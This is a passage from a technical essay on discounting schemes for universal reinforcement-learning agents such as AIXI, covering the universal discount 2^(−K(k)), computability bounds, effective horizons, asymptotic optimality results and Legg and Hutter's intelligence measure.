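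Geometric discounting also has a lifetime interpretation, in which the agent faces the same risk of stopping in every cycle and maximizes its total reward. Neither the constant risk nor the maximization of total reward carries over to the universal discount. An agent unsure of the size of a constant risk would use a mixture of geometric discounts, and Neyman points out that in such a mixture the ratio of each weight to the one before never falls. Under the universal discount, the ratio δ_{k+1}/δ_k falls at every power of two, so uncertainty about a constant risk cannot produce these weights.

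Maximizing the total reward fails for a different reason. Cycle k would then get a weight equal to the chance of reaching it, which is proportional to Γ_k. These weights add up to the sum of m · 2^(−K(m)) over all m. Each term is at least a constant divided by log² m, so the sum is infinite. The agent has to value the average reward instead, so a perfect life of ten cycles counts as much as a perfect life of a million. Valuing the average is a substantive choice that the prior does not justify.

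Averaging over the agent's whole life, including the part already past, also matters because it keeps the agent from changing its plans. Suppose the agent is equally likely to live for 10 or 11 cycles. In cycle 1, the weight of cycle 10 is 1/10 + 1/11 and that of cycle 11 is 1/11 (leaving out the common factor of one half), a ratio of 2.1. The agent would therefore plan to pass up a reward of 0.4 in cycle 10 for a reward of 1 in cycle 11. If it reaches cycle 10 and averages only over the cycles it has left, the weights become 1 + 1/2 and 1/2, a ratio of 3, and it takes the 0.4 instead. If it averages over its whole life, the ratio stays at 2.1 and it keeps to its plan.

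### What the repair gives up

The repair changes the weights of most cycles little. Among cycles with a given number of digits, the fraction whose weight falls by more than a factor of 2^s is at most a constant times 2^(−s). The large losses fall on simple cycles. In the toy code, the weight of cycle 10^100 drops from 2^(−20) to 2^(−350). A designer who uses the new weights as upper limits on the reward can no longer imitate a discount that favours such cycles.

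The monotone version also depends on how cycles are counted, so the designer has to decide what counts as one cycle, as with the quadratic discount. Renaming cycle k as cycle 2^k changes the universal weights by at most a constant factor. In the toy code, the weight of cycle 20 falls from 2^(−10) to 2^(−14) when it becomes cycle 1,048,576. The monotone weight falls from 2^(−10) to 2^(−29), and the loss grows without limit for later cycles.

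Some of the favouritism remains on a larger scale. The formula for γ̂_k still contains the complexity of ⌊log k⌋, so the period in which cycle numbers have n binary digits has a large total weight if n is simple. The agent cares far more about the period with n = 2^100 than about most periods with similar n. Each period is twice as long as the one before, so this preference is compatible with weights that never rise and with Neyman's principle. The agent will not delay a single reward to reach a favoured period, but it may accept many poor periods in exchange for a good one that it favours.

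## What does it cost that the weights cannot be computed?

The monotone weights γ̂_k are as uncomputable as the original ones, so an agent that multiplies its rewards by either kind has to work with estimates. If 2^(−K(k)) is only an upper bound on the rewards, the agent doesn't need K. How much worse the agent does with estimates depends on what it has to find out.

### Weights, shares and horizons

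A program can approximate each weight 2^(−K(k)) only from below, and the same is true of the remaining weight Γ_k, which is a sum of such weights.

The agent's value V_k also depends on ratios, such as the share of the remaining weight that lies on cycle k, and estimates of a ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the estimates are 2^(−20) for cycle k and 2^(−10) for Γ_k, which makes the share about 0.1 percent. Finding a 12-bit program for k raises the share to about 20 percent, and then finding an 8-bit program for a later cycle lowers it to about 5 percent. The estimates of the ratio eventually converge, because the estimates of both its parts converge and Γ_k is positive.

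No program can approach the shares γ_k/Γ_k from one side only. If a program's estimates only fell, they would be upper bounds on the shares, and also on the weights, because Γ_k is at most 1. Since the shares tend to zero, the program could then find a weight below any given positive fraction, which no program can do for the universal discount. If the estimates only rose, subtracting them from one would give falling upper bounds on Γ_{k+1}/Γ_k. Multiplying these bounds over successive cycles would give upper bounds on Γ_{k+h}/Γ_k. Searching for an h whose bound is below one half would then give a computable upper bound on the horizon, which does not exist.

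Logicians rank such problems in the arithmetical hierarchy by how many nested searches they require. The statement that cycle k weighs more than 1/1,000 is at level Σ_1, because a search will eventually confirm it if it is true. Its negation is at level Π_1, because the same search will eventually refute it if it is false. Questions at both levels make up level Δ_1, and these are the ones a program can decide. Questions at the second level need one search inside another. Whether a program halts on every input is at level Π_2, because one has to go through all the inputs and search for a halting time for each.

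Level Δ_2, where Σ_2 and Π_2 overlap, contains the quantities that a program can compute in the limit. The program produces an endless series of estimates that may rise and fall but converge to the true value, and it never indicates how close they are. Equivalently, a machine that could look up whether any given program halts could compute these quantities to any accuracy. Computing the quantities in level Δ_3 requires a machine that can also look up the answers to second-level questions.

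The weights and the remaining weight are at level Σ_1, and the shares are at level Δ_2. Leike proves that the predictions of Solomonoff induction, the theory of learning behind AIXI's beliefs, are also at Δ_2 but at neither Σ_1 nor Π_1. Like the shares, these predictions are ratios of two quantities that a program can approach only from below.

The effective horizon is also computable in the limit. Only a tie, where Γ_{k+h} is exactly half of Γ_k, could prevent this. In a tie, Γ_{k+h} would equal the sum of the h weights before it, which is a rational number. A program with this number built in could bound the error in its estimates of the later weights, so the weights would be computable. Since they are not, a tie cannot occur.

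### How incomputable is AIXI?

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places the agent in this hierarchy. Leike and Hutter require an ideal agent to be at least computable in the limit, because otherwise it could not guide practical research.

AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. If it were, a computable environment could simulate it and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent acted like AIXI, then 1 in every cycle after the agent first acted differently. AIXI would learn to predict this environment along its own path, so the reward it expected from following its policy would fall towards zero. But the probability it assigned to this environment would keep the expected reward for departing from that policy above a fixed positive number. AIXI would therefore eventually depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

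Leike and Hutter's best upper bound for AIXI is Δ_3. The value of each action is at Δ_2, but an exactly optimal agent also has to recognize ties, and testing whether two values are equal is harder than finding the larger one when they differ. An agent that accepts a loss of ε can ignore ties. Leike and Hutter call a policy ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible after every history, and prove that an ε-optimal AIXI is computable in the limit. For some universal machines, access to such an agent with ε = 1/9 would be enough to solve the halting problem.

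These results depend on how one defines value when an environment may stop producing observations. Hutter's 2005 definition counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever. An agent using it would choose a tiny reward in an environment that continues forever over a reward of 1 just before the environment ends. With an infinite horizon, this definition also raises the upper bounds by one level, to Δ_4 for the optimal agent and Δ_3 for the ε-optimal one. Leike and Hutter therefore count every reward that the agent receives.

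### What the results assume about the discount

Leike and Hutter assume that the discount is lower semicomputable, and 2^(−K(k)) meets this condition. In his thesis, Leike generally assumes that the discount is computable, but he states the lemma about values for every lower semicomputable discount. Before dividing by Γ_k, the value is a sum of products of weights, rewards and probabilities. None of these is negative, and the estimates of the weights and probabilities only rise, so the estimates of the sum rise too. The value is therefore a ratio of two quantities that a program can approach from below, so it is in Δ_2.

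This argument fails if a program can approximate the weights only in the limit. A machine that can look up halting answers can still compute each weight, but in general it can only approach their infinite sum from below. The ratio may then be at Δ_3, which raises the upper bounds for both agents by one level. Some discounts outside the class avoid this. For example, the enlarged universal weights √Γ_k − √Γ_{k+1} have remaining weight √Γ_k, which the machine can compute directly.

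A defender of the universal discount can therefore reply that AIXI is incomputable anyway. An ε-optimal AIXI is computable in the limit with either a computable discount or the universal one. Leike and Hutter's bounds are the same even for an agent that adds up its rewards over a fixed lifetime.

### When the agent knows its environment

The reply fails when AIXI's beliefs are not the obstacle to computing a policy. Leike and Hutter prove that if an agent knows its environment, and that environment is computable, then a computable discount makes an ε-optimal policy computable. This is because the agent can stop planning at the cycle after which at most a fraction ε/2 of the remaining weight is still to come.

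This proof requires both the weights and the horizon to be computable, as they are for the usual discounts. The discount built earlier from equal pieces of the weights of halting programs has computable weights, but its horizon eventually exceeds every computable function. The following example shows that the result does not hold for that discount or for the universal one.

An environment spells out the text of a program, one random bit per cycle, in a code that marks where the text ends. The agent receives no reward during this time. In the next cycle, k, it must choose between two options:

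- The safe option pays 1/2 in every cycle from then on.
- The risky option pays 0 until the program halts and 1 in every cycle after that. The environment runs the program one step per cycle.

By a standard result of computability theory, a program can use its own text. So for any computable policy, one can write a program that computes which option the policy chooses when the environment spells out that program's text. The program halts if the policy chooses the safe option and runs forever if the policy takes the risk.

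If the policy takes the risk, it gets nothing and loses the 1/2 it could have had by playing safe. If it plays safe, the program halts after simulating the policy, which takes a computable time f(k), and the risky option would have been worth Γ_{k+f(k)}/Γ_k. Padding the program's text makes k arbitrarily large and brings this ratio arbitrarily close to 1, so the policy again loses nearly 1/2. So no computable policy is ε-optimal in this environment for any ε below 1/2.

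An agent with a computable horizon avoids the trap by running the program until future rewards carry almost no weight. If the program has not halted by then, the risky option is worth almost nothing.

The table combines Leike and Hutter's results with this derivation.

| Agent | Computable weights and horizon | Universal discount |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, ε-optimal | computable | in general only in the limit |
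| Knows its environment, optimal | in the limit | at most Δ_3 |
| AIXI, ε-optimal | in the limit | in the limit |
| AIXI, optimal | at most Δ_3 | at most Δ_3 |

The universal discount is thus a second source of incomputability, which is easy to miss because AIXI's beliefs are already incomputable. If a designer replaced those beliefs with a short list of computable environments, an ε-optimal agent would be computable under a geometric or quadratic discount, but not in general under the universal one. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) also proves many of its theorems only for computable discounts, and notes that all the well-known discounts are computable.

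### An agent that keeps improving its estimates

A real agent could run programs for longer as it ages and use the best weights found so far. Its estimates of the weights would rise at different times for different cycles, which would change the ratios between the weights it uses. A time-consistent agent must keep these ratios fixed, so this agent would sometimes change its plans merely because it had calculated more.

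The toy code uses 348 bits for the cycle whose number is the first 100 digits of π, and as many for a cycle with a patternless number of about the same size. An agent that starts with these estimates prefers a reward of 1 in the patternless cycle to a reward of 1/2 in the π cycle. If it later finds a 150-bit program that computes these digits of π, the weight it gives the π cycle grows by a factor of 2^198, and it switches to the smaller reward, although nothing in its environment has changed.

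Lattimore and Hutter examine what an agent should do if it knows its weights will change. It can treat its later selves as the other players in a game and look for a policy that none of them has a reason to abandon. Such a policy always exists, but there may be several with different rewards. If the agent looks two cycles ahead and the button gives a reward of (k − 1)/k, one such policy presses it in odd cycles and another in even cycles.

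This approach requires the agent to know all its later lists of weights. Here a definite calculation produces each list, so the agent could work it out in advance. But then it would already have the better estimates and could use them at once.

### How much the changes of plan cost

Lattimore and Hutter's continuity theorem limits the damage. It measures regret, meaning the value of the agent's original plan minus the value of what it actually does, both judged by its first list of weights. Let D(j, k) be the total difference between the lists of cycles j and k, added up over the cycles that are still to come in both. Then

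regret ≤ ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + ... + D(t − 1, t),

where t is a cycle from which on the original plan is expected to earn at most ε, by the first list.

The long sum stays small if the estimates only rise. If the estimate for some cycle goes from 2^(−30) to 2^(−20) and then to 2^(−12), the two increases add up to 2^(−12) − 2^(−30), the last estimate minus the first. So no cycle can contribute more than its true weight minus its first estimate. Let U be the total of these differences over all cycles, which is the weight the agent had not yet discovered at the start. The long sum is at most U, and so is D(1, t). Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the regret is at most 2U, however long the agent runs.

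A direct argument halves this bound. If each past cycle keeps the weight estimate the agent had when the cycle arrived, the weighted total the agent expects, including past rewards, never falls when it revises its weights or plan. A higher estimate can only raise the total of the current plan, and the agent switches only to a plan with a total at least as high. On average, it therefore ends up with at least the total it planned for in cycle 1. Weighting the same rewards by the first list lowers this total by at most U, so the regret is at most U.

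The same limit applies if we judge the agent by the true weights. These are at least as large as the estimates, so the agent's true total is also at least what it planned for. The true weights exceed the first list by U in total, so no other policy could have earned more than U above what the agent planned for. An agent that had discovered 99 percent of the total weight before it started would lose at most 1 percent of that weight.

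Lattimore and Hutter show that agents with other changing lists of weights can lose nearly as much as their theorem allows. Their example is an agent that gives equal weight to all future cycles before some date and none to the current one. It keeps postponing its reward because it always expects a slightly better one in the next cycle. The weight it gives each cycle falls to zero when that cycle arrives, which cannot happen when the estimated weights only rise.

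A designer can make U as small as desired by running programs for long enough before starting the agent, but has no general way to tell when to stop. To bring U below 2^(−n), the search must have found every cycle that weighs more than that, including cycle BP(n − 1). Printing that number takes at least about as many steps as it has digits, and the number of digits grows faster than every computable function of n.

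### The same agent at a later age

The guarantee weakens as the agent ages, because the agent in cycle k cares only about the weight that remains. Suppose that by cycle k it has run programs for f(k) steps, where f is any computable function. The programs that have halted by then have printed no number above some computable limit g(k). All the weight it has discovered therefore lies before cycle g(k) + 1, and its share of the remaining weight is at most

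1 − Γ_{g(k)+1}/Γ_k,

which tends to zero. However generous the computable schedule, the agent eventually knows of almost none of the weight that still matters. Applied from cycle k onward, the bound on regret becomes the undiscovered share of Γ_k, which tends to 1. Such a bound says nothing, because values always lie between 0 and 1.

When the agent knows no shorter program for a cycle's number k, it could use the weight c/(k log² k), which comes from a program that writes k out in full. This hardly helps, because these weights add up to only about c/log k from cycle k onward, while the true total Γ_k falls more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

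An agent that gives undiscovered cycles no weight can lose nearly all the value available to it. Suppose that in cycle k it has two offers. The first gives a reward of 1 in every cycle up to g(k) and nothing afterwards, and the second gives nothing up to g(k) and a reward of 1 in every later cycle. The agent values the first offer at 1 and the second at 0. By the true weights, the first offer's value tends to 0 as k grows and the second's tends to 1. The loss is still small when measured from cycle 1, because it is at most Γ_k in the original units, and Γ_k tends to zero.

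The discount built from equal pieces avoids the changes of plan, because the agent can compute each weight exactly and never has to revise it. But its horizon is just as much of a problem for an agent that plans only up to a computable date.

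## Can an agent with such a horizon learn to act well?

Even an agent with unlimited computing power has to learn which environment it is in, and exploring takes time it could have used to collect rewards. Under the universal discount, exploring sacrifices little of the discounted future reward, because nearly all the remaining weight eventually lies beyond any computable date. But the agent has no experience of the cycles after that date.

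### Strong and weak optimality

At cycle k, given everything the agent has done so far, the shortfall D_k is the best value still obtainable by someone who knows the environment, minus the value the agent's own policy obtains. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses D_k to define two standards. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if D_k tends to 0 in every one of them. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every one of them, the mean of D_1, ..., D_n tends to 0 as n grows. The weak standard allows infinitely many serious mistakes, provided that the fraction of time they take up tends to 0.

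Both standards measure the agent's performance starting from the situation its own actions have led to. An agent that falls into a trap where every action gives zero reward has no shortfall from then on, so it counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter think this is unavoidable for an agent that has to learn in environments where some mistakes are irreversible.

### Three impossibility results

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. An environment can run the policy's program and give reward 0 for the action the policy chooses and reward 1 for any other, so the shortfall is always 1. This argument works for every discount, including the universal one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) add in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that a simple modification of the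 argument rules out strong optimality for computable policies that randomize.

The other two results also cover uncomputable policies, but they depend on the discount. If the discount is computable, no policy is strongly optimal. The proof uses two environments, each with two actions, up and down.

In the first environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0. Call a run of downs heavy if it covers more than a quarter of the weight that remained when it began. At the start of a heavy run, the agent's value is at most 3/8, while always playing up would give it 1/2. A strongly optimal policy therefore makes no heavy runs after some cycle T.

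The second environment is identical up to cycle T. After that, up still gives a reward of 1/2, but completing a run of downs that sacrifices reward makes down give 1 for ever. The policy gets the same rewards as in the first environment, so it behaves the same way and never completes the run. Its value stays at or below 1/2. An agent that always plays down has a value of at least 3/4, because the cycle responsible for the sacrifice already gives a reward of 1. The policy therefore falls short by at least 1/4 in every cycle after T.

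The second environment must compute the horizon to detect a run that loses significant reward. Its program can contain the number T, but if no program can compute the horizon, the environment is not computable and falls outside the class. Lattimore and Hutter state the theorem for computable discounts, but the proof needs a computable horizon, which is a stronger condition. The proof therefore does not cover the computable discount built earlier from equal pieces of the weights of halting programs.

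The third result is that under the quadratic discount, no policy is even weakly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter prove it with a similar pair of environments, in which a run of downs from cycle t to cycle 2t unlocks the prize. One can also derive it from the first proof. Suppose an agent has a shortfall of D_n in cycle n. In an earlier cycle s, it could have planned to act exactly as it did until cycle n and then switch to the best continuation. That plan would have added Γ_n · D_n to its weighted total, so

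D_s ≥ (Γ_n/Γ_s) · D_n.

Under the quadratic discount, Γ_n/Γ_s equals s/n, which averages just over 1/2 for s from 1 to n. The mean shortfall over the first n cycles is therefore at least D_n/2. By the first proof, every policy has a shortfall of at least 1/8 infinitely often in one of the two environments, so its mean shortfall there is at least 1/16 infinitely often.

Lattimore and Hutter expected their result to extend to other computable discounts whose horizons grow at least in proportion to k, but they expected the proof to be messy. The inequality gives a short proof if the horizon is computable and a fixed share of the remaining weight always lies beyond cycle 2k. The power and near-harmonic discounts meet these conditions.

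### Does the universal discount escape?

The universal discount meets the condition on the remaining weight, but its horizon is not computable. Since Γ_{100s}/Γ_s tends to 1, the inequality still implies that a shortfall in a late cycle n comes with nearly the same shortfall in every cycle from n/100 to n. Therefore, if a deterministic policy is weakly optimal in a deterministic environment, it is also strongly optimal there.

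Replacing the horizon with a computable function does not repair the impossibility proof either. Suppose the agent knows it is in either the first up/down environment or a variant of it. In each variant, a run of downs from some cycle t to cycle f(t) unlocks the prize, where f is an increasing computable function and t has to come after some date T. The agent can work through a list of all such functions, returning to each infinitely often. (No program can produce this list, but the agent need not be computable.) Before the j-th test, it waits until the run would take up at most 2^(−j) of the remaining weight. This always happens eventually, because Γ_{f(k)}/Γ_k tends to 1.

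The tests from the j-th onward then reduce the agent's value by about 2^(1−j) in total, which tends to 0 as j grows. If there is no prize, the agent's value approaches 1/2, the best possible. If there is one, the agent eventually finds it and plays down forever. This deterministic policy is strongly optimal for the whole family of environments. No deterministic policy is strongly optimal for the family under a discount with a computable horizon, because the family then contains the environments used in the impossibility proof.

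Learning to act well is harder in the full class of computable environments. The wait for a reward may depend on when some program halts, as in the earlier choice between a safe and a risky option, so it may have no computable bound. An agent that is unsure whether the reward will come can find out only by waiting, which may use up most of the remaining weight.

Lattimore and Hutter thought it likely that some uncomputable discounts allow strong optimality, but they expected such discounts to be pathological and unrealistic. They mentioned 2^(−K(k)) as a discount that may have nice theoretical properties, but did not say whether it allows strong optimality. They also stressed how surprising it is that far-sightedness can make even weak optimality impossible, and called for a complete classification of the discounts that permit weak optimality.

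If 2^(−K(k)) is only an upper limit on the rewards, a designer can make the agent imitate a quadratic discounter, and by the third result no policy is then weakly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter similarly observe that replacing the discount with a limit of 1 on each environment's total reward preserves all their negative results but not their positive result for geometric discounting.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

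Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some of them. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any fixed prior. The title of the later journal version, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (Orseau, 2013), restricts the result to computable horizons.

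Leike's version of the proof shows why the restriction matters. One action gives reward 1/2. The other, taken in cycle t, leads to a stretch without reward that lasts until at most 1/t of the remaining discount weight is left. Suppose AIXI tried the second action infinitely often. Its expectations about its own future become accurate, so it would eventually expect almost nothing at those moments. But it always gives the true environment at least its prior weight w, and therefore expects at least w/2 from acting optimally. This contradiction means AIXI tries the second action only finitely often. If the environment makes that action much better after AIXI has stopped trying it, AIXI does not discover the change.

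This proof also needs the environment to compute the horizon, so that the punishment is long enough. Under the universal discount, a punishment of any computable length eventually removes almost none of the agent's remaining discounted reward, so the proof fails.

Still, for some choices of universal machine, AIXI is not even weakly optimal under the universal discount. Suppose the action up always gives reward 1/2 and down always gives reward 1. A suitable dogmatic prior of the kind Leike and Hutter construct makes AIXI play up forever, so it falls short by 1/2 in every cycle. It is unknown whether a less contrived machine would help.

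Orseau maintains that AIXI's behaviour is still the most rational, even where it is not asymptotically optimal. An agent that stops exploring has judged, by its own beliefs, that further exploration is not worth the reward it would lose, but asymptotic optimality requires it to explore anyway.

### Agents that keep exploring

For the geometric discount, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal policy. It acts as if the true environment were the first one in a fixed list that fits its history. In cycle k, it also starts a burst of about log k random actions with probability 1/k. The bursts eventually grow longer than the geometric horizon, which is constant, but the fraction of time they take up shrinks to zero. Lattimore's later agent, BayesExp, adds phases of deliberate information-gathering to an agent like AIXI. Leike reports that BayesExp is weakly optimal if its horizon grows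 more slowly than k.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) states that such slow growth is also necessary for weak optimality. If this held for every discount, no policy could be weakly optimal under the universal one. But the 2011 proofs support it only for computable horizons and do not carry over to the universal discount, so it appears to be open whether any policy is weakly or strongly optimal under that discount in all computable environments.

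Agents that randomize can do better than the 2011 theorem allows. Cohen and colleagues describe one such agent, Inq, which is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including those with random outcomes, if its horizon is bounded. In each cycle, Inq may take a step of an "expedition", a plan of m steps chosen to teach it as much as possible about its environment. The less it expects to learn, the less likely it is to take the step. It never commits to a whole expedition, because an agent locked into long expeditions would repeatedly have a large shortfall.

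The proof shows that for any fixed m, Inq's predictions about the next m cycles become accurate for every course of action. This is enough when the horizon is bounded, because some fixed m then covers nearly all the remaining weight. If the horizon grows, the agent needs accurate predictions over longer and longer periods, and the horizon may grow faster than the agent can learn. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that strong optimality is then impossible, but leave the question open. The universal discount is an extreme case because the number of cycles Inq would have to predict grows faster than every computable function.

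Kim and Lee's model-free agent of 2026 has a similar limitation. It learns to predict its own discounted return over the next H cycles, and it must wait H cycles to check each prediction. With suitable settings, its shortfall eventually stays below any chosen ε under geometric discounting. The extension to other discounts covers only those that fall faster than a geometric one, which also have bounded horizons.

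In simpler environments, a growing horizon is an advantage. Leike reports a theorem by Hutter on ergodic environments with finitely many states, where the agent can always recover from its mistakes. An agent that maximizes its expected reward over a mixture of such environments is strongly optimal if its horizon grows without limit. It can explore the whole environment to any desired accuracy in a fixed number of cycles, which take up a vanishing share of its horizon. With a bounded horizon, a bad prior can keep it from ever exploring enough. The universal discount satisfies the growing-horizon condition as Leike states it.

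One guarantee covers the universal discount even in general environments. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore et al., 2016) studies an agent that picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for one effective horizon, and then picks again. The paper proves that the agent's shortfall from optimal value in cycle k, averaged over all the ways events could turn out, tends to 0 as k grows. The theorem requires only that the discount have a finite total and that the true environment be on the agent's countable list of candidates.

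The length of the horizon does not matter here because the agent's predictions about its entire future under its own policy become accurate. In the deterministic case, every false candidate either makes a wrong prediction at some point along the agent's path or agrees with the truth for ever. The total belief in candidates that will make a mistake but have not yet done so tends to 0 over time, however late that mistake would come. Since the agent keeps picking the true environment with a probability that does not vanish, its predictions also become accurate for the best course of action.

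Leike and colleagues call this optimality in mean. It allows infinitely many bad mistakes as long as their probability tends to 0. Under the universal discount it is the weakest of the three standards, because the inequality between shortfalls also holds on average for agents that randomize. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. An agent that picks the wrong environment acts as if it were in that environment for a whole effective horizon, which eventually exceeds any computable length of time.

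Leike and colleagues also ask when such an agent's loss of undiscounted reward per cycle tends to zero. Their theorem requires an environment in which the agent can recover from its mistakes, weights that never rise, and a horizon that grows more slowly than k. Making the universal discount monotone satisfies the condition on the weights but not the one on the horizon.

The agent that tests for prizes in the up/down environments shows that a strongly optimal policy can still have a poor average reward. One of the functions on its list is f(k) = 2^k. If it starts testing this function in cycle t and there is no prize, it earns nothing until cycle 2^t, by which time its average reward has fallen almost to 0. It repeats the test infinitely often, so its average reward keeps falling back towards 0, although always playing up would have kept it at 1/2. The agent's discount gives the reward lost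 in these tests almost no weight.

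## What have Hutter and others used instead?

Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (January 2006) recommends quadratic discounting, with weights 1/k². These behave almost exactly like the weights 1/(k(k + 1)) in the earlier examples, so the agent's effective horizon is roughly its age. The paper does not mention the universal discount. The chapter that favours the universal discount appeared a year later.

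### The case for quadratic weights

Hutter's first reason is that nobody has to choose a time scale in advance. In December 2000 he had already called weights of the form k^(−α) scale invariant. Suppose the weight is 1/k² and each cycle becomes ten times shorter. The moment that used to be cycle k is now cycle 10k, so its weight shrinks by a factor of 100. This factor is the same for every moment, so the agent's choices don't change. Geometric discounting lacks this property, because a factor of 0.95 per second discounts the future much faster than a factor of 0.95 per minute.

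The exponent still has to be chosen. With weights k^(−α), the horizon is about (2^(1/(α−1)) − 1) · k, which is 3k for an exponent of 1.5, k for 2 and 0.4k for 3. Hutter's second reason, the rough match with human planning, supports an exponent of 2, but it is weak because few people of 80 plan for the next 80 years, and people plan around a limited lifespan, which Hutter's agent does not have.

The third reason comes from his theorems on average reward. With a power discount, the discounted value converges if and only if the average reward does. A run of good or bad rewards noticeably changes the running average only if it lasts for a fixed share of the time elapsed so far, and it noticeably changes the discounted value only if it fills a fixed share of the horizon. Under a power discount, the horizon is proportional to the time elapsed, so the two conditions coincide. The equivalence holds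 for every exponent above 1, so it supports power discounts in general, not the quadratic in particular.

The holiday example, in which s days of work earn s² days off, shows what a growing horizon achieves. Suppose a quadratic agent starts a stint of work on a late day k, and that the days it will work from then on have a total weight of C · k^(−3/2). If it works for s = √(xk) days, it gives up a weight of about s/k² = √x · k^(−3/2), and its next stint starts around day (1 + x)k. Therefore

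C = √x + C · (1 + x)^(−3/2),

and C is smallest when x is about 0.72. The agent works for about 0.85√k days and rests for about 0.72k. On day 10,000 that means 85 days of work and about 7,200 of rest, and on day one million it means 850 and about 720,000. The share of holidays tends to 100 percent, while the geometric agents repeat the same short stints for ever.

Looking further ahead would change little here. By the same calculation, an agent with the near-harmonic discount, whose horizon is about k², eventually works in stints of about 1.27√k days, which is only about 50% longer.

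### The earlier complaint

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter was uneasy about a limited horizon on theoretical grounds, and the 2006 paper does not answer that concern.

An example from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which proposes a mathematical definition of machine intelligence, shows how much the limit matters. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. The second agent's total exceeds the first's only after cycle 640.

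Under the quadratic discount, the agent's choice depends on its age. In cycle 1, only 1/81 of the weight lies beyond the first 80 cycles, so exploring is worth about 0.21 and the agent takes the 0.9 instead. In cycle 1,000, about 93 percent of the remaining weight lies beyond the next 80 cycles, so exploring is worth 0.94 and the agent explores. Its preference switches at cycle 560. A geometric agent with γ = 0.95 values exploring at 0.21 at every age, so it never explores.

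The quadratic agent is short-sighted early on, so it loses a few hundred cycles even if the chance to explore stays open. If the chance closes before cycle 560, the loss is permanent. A designer could number the first cycle 1,000 instead of 1, but would then have to choose that number.

Growing older doesn't always make the agent patient enough. Suppose that in cycle k it must choose between a reward of 0.01 in every cycle from now on and a reward of 1 in every cycle after k², with nothing before then. The quadratic discount gives the second offer a value of 1/k, which shrinks as the agent ages, so from cycle 101 onward the agent takes the small reward. Under the near-harmonic discount, the second offer is worth about 1/2. Under the universal discount, its value tends to 1, as it would for any other computable delay. Whether that justifies an uncomputable discount depends on whether the agent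 will ever face such offers, and Hutter gave no example of a practical task that needs more than a quadratic horizon.

### Limiting the total reward instead

Legg and Hutter want a single measure of intelligence with no parameter to adjust. Their measure multiplies an agent's value in each computable environment μ by 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for that environment, and adds up the results. This weights environments by their complexity but leaves open how to weight rewards over time within each one. Legg and Hutter reject geometric discounting because of its fixed horizon. They call quadratic discounting a more promising candidate for "universal discounting", but then propose something simpler.

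They argue that a discount keeps the sum of rewards finite and sets how much rewards count at different times. An environment can do both itself if its total reward can never exceed 1. The value is then the expected sum of all rewards, with no weights. An earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, makes the same proposal and notes its drawback, that the environments must meet an additional condition.

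Critics objected that no such limit exists in the universe. Legg and Hutter reply that the universe does not contain rewards either. A reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, as pain is when someone touches something hot. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the world and gives the agent rewards, and the limit would apply to that system. They include the goal system in the environment for simplicity.

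#### How this differs from a ceiling on each reward

The scheme resembles the reading of Hutter's proposal in which 2^(−K(k)) is an upper limit on the reward in cycle k. In both, the agent adds up its rewards without weighting them. If the rewards stay within that limit, their total is also at most 1, by the Kraft inequality.

The limit on total reward and the ceiling on each reward are even closer for an agent that follows a fixed computable policy. In a computable environment, its expected rewards form a computable sequence that sums to at most 1. By Levin's theorem, the expected reward at time k is at most a constant times 2^(−K(k)), so the limit implies the ceiling up to a constant factor.

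The difference appears when the agent can choose the time of its reward. A button that gives a single reward of (k − 1)/k if the agent first presses it in cycle k satisfies Legg and Hutter's condition. Without a discount, waiting another cycle always brings a larger reward, so no policy is optimal. Limiting the reward in each cycle k to 2^(−K(k)) would exclude this button, because the rewards after cycle k could then never add up to more than Γ_{k+1}.

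Lattimore and Hutter try to exclude such cases by requiring that the expected reward still to come tends to zero under each policy. They state that a best policy then always exists, but the button is a counterexample, since every policy presses it at most once and earns nothing afterwards. Their proof works if the expected reward still to come has a bound that shrinks to zero and is the same for all policies, as it does under the ceiling. The lack of a best policy is a problem for AIXI, which is defined as the best policy, but it matters little for a measure that only scores given agents.

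#### Who decides when rewards arrive

With the ceiling, the agent's designer chooses the rewards, within limits that are the same in every environment. In Legg and Hutter's scheme, each environment has its own timing of rewards, which can depend on what the agent does. Lattimore and Hutter find this elegant because it can express far more complex preferences about time than a list of weights can. But they point out that a discount gives whoever controls the agent an explicit way to adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

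Anyone who builds a specific environment must still choose a discount. A game that gives a reward of 1 for each win reaches the limit on total reward with the first win, so its rewards must shrink according to some schedule. Legg and Hutter themselves suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to keep the total bounded.

Their measure avoids choosing one schedule by including all the computable ones, and this brings back the universal discount. Take a task that gives the agent a score between 0 and 1 in each cycle. For every computable discount γ with a total of at most 1, there is an environment that pays γ_k times the score in cycle k. Give each of these environments the weight 2^(−K(γ)), in keeping with the measure's preference for simplicity. For an agent that ignores the size of its payments, the score in cycle k then has the combined weight

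Σ_γ 2^(−K(γ)) · γ_k.

This sum equals 2^(−K(k)) up to a constant factor. The lower bound holds because one of the schedules pays only in cycle k, and describing that schedule takes little more than describing k. The upper bound holds because the sum is part of a mixture like the one in the proof of Levin's theorem, and 2^(−K(k)) dominates every such mixture. An agent that does watch its payments can learn which schedule it faces and adapt to it.

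#### Using the measure in practice

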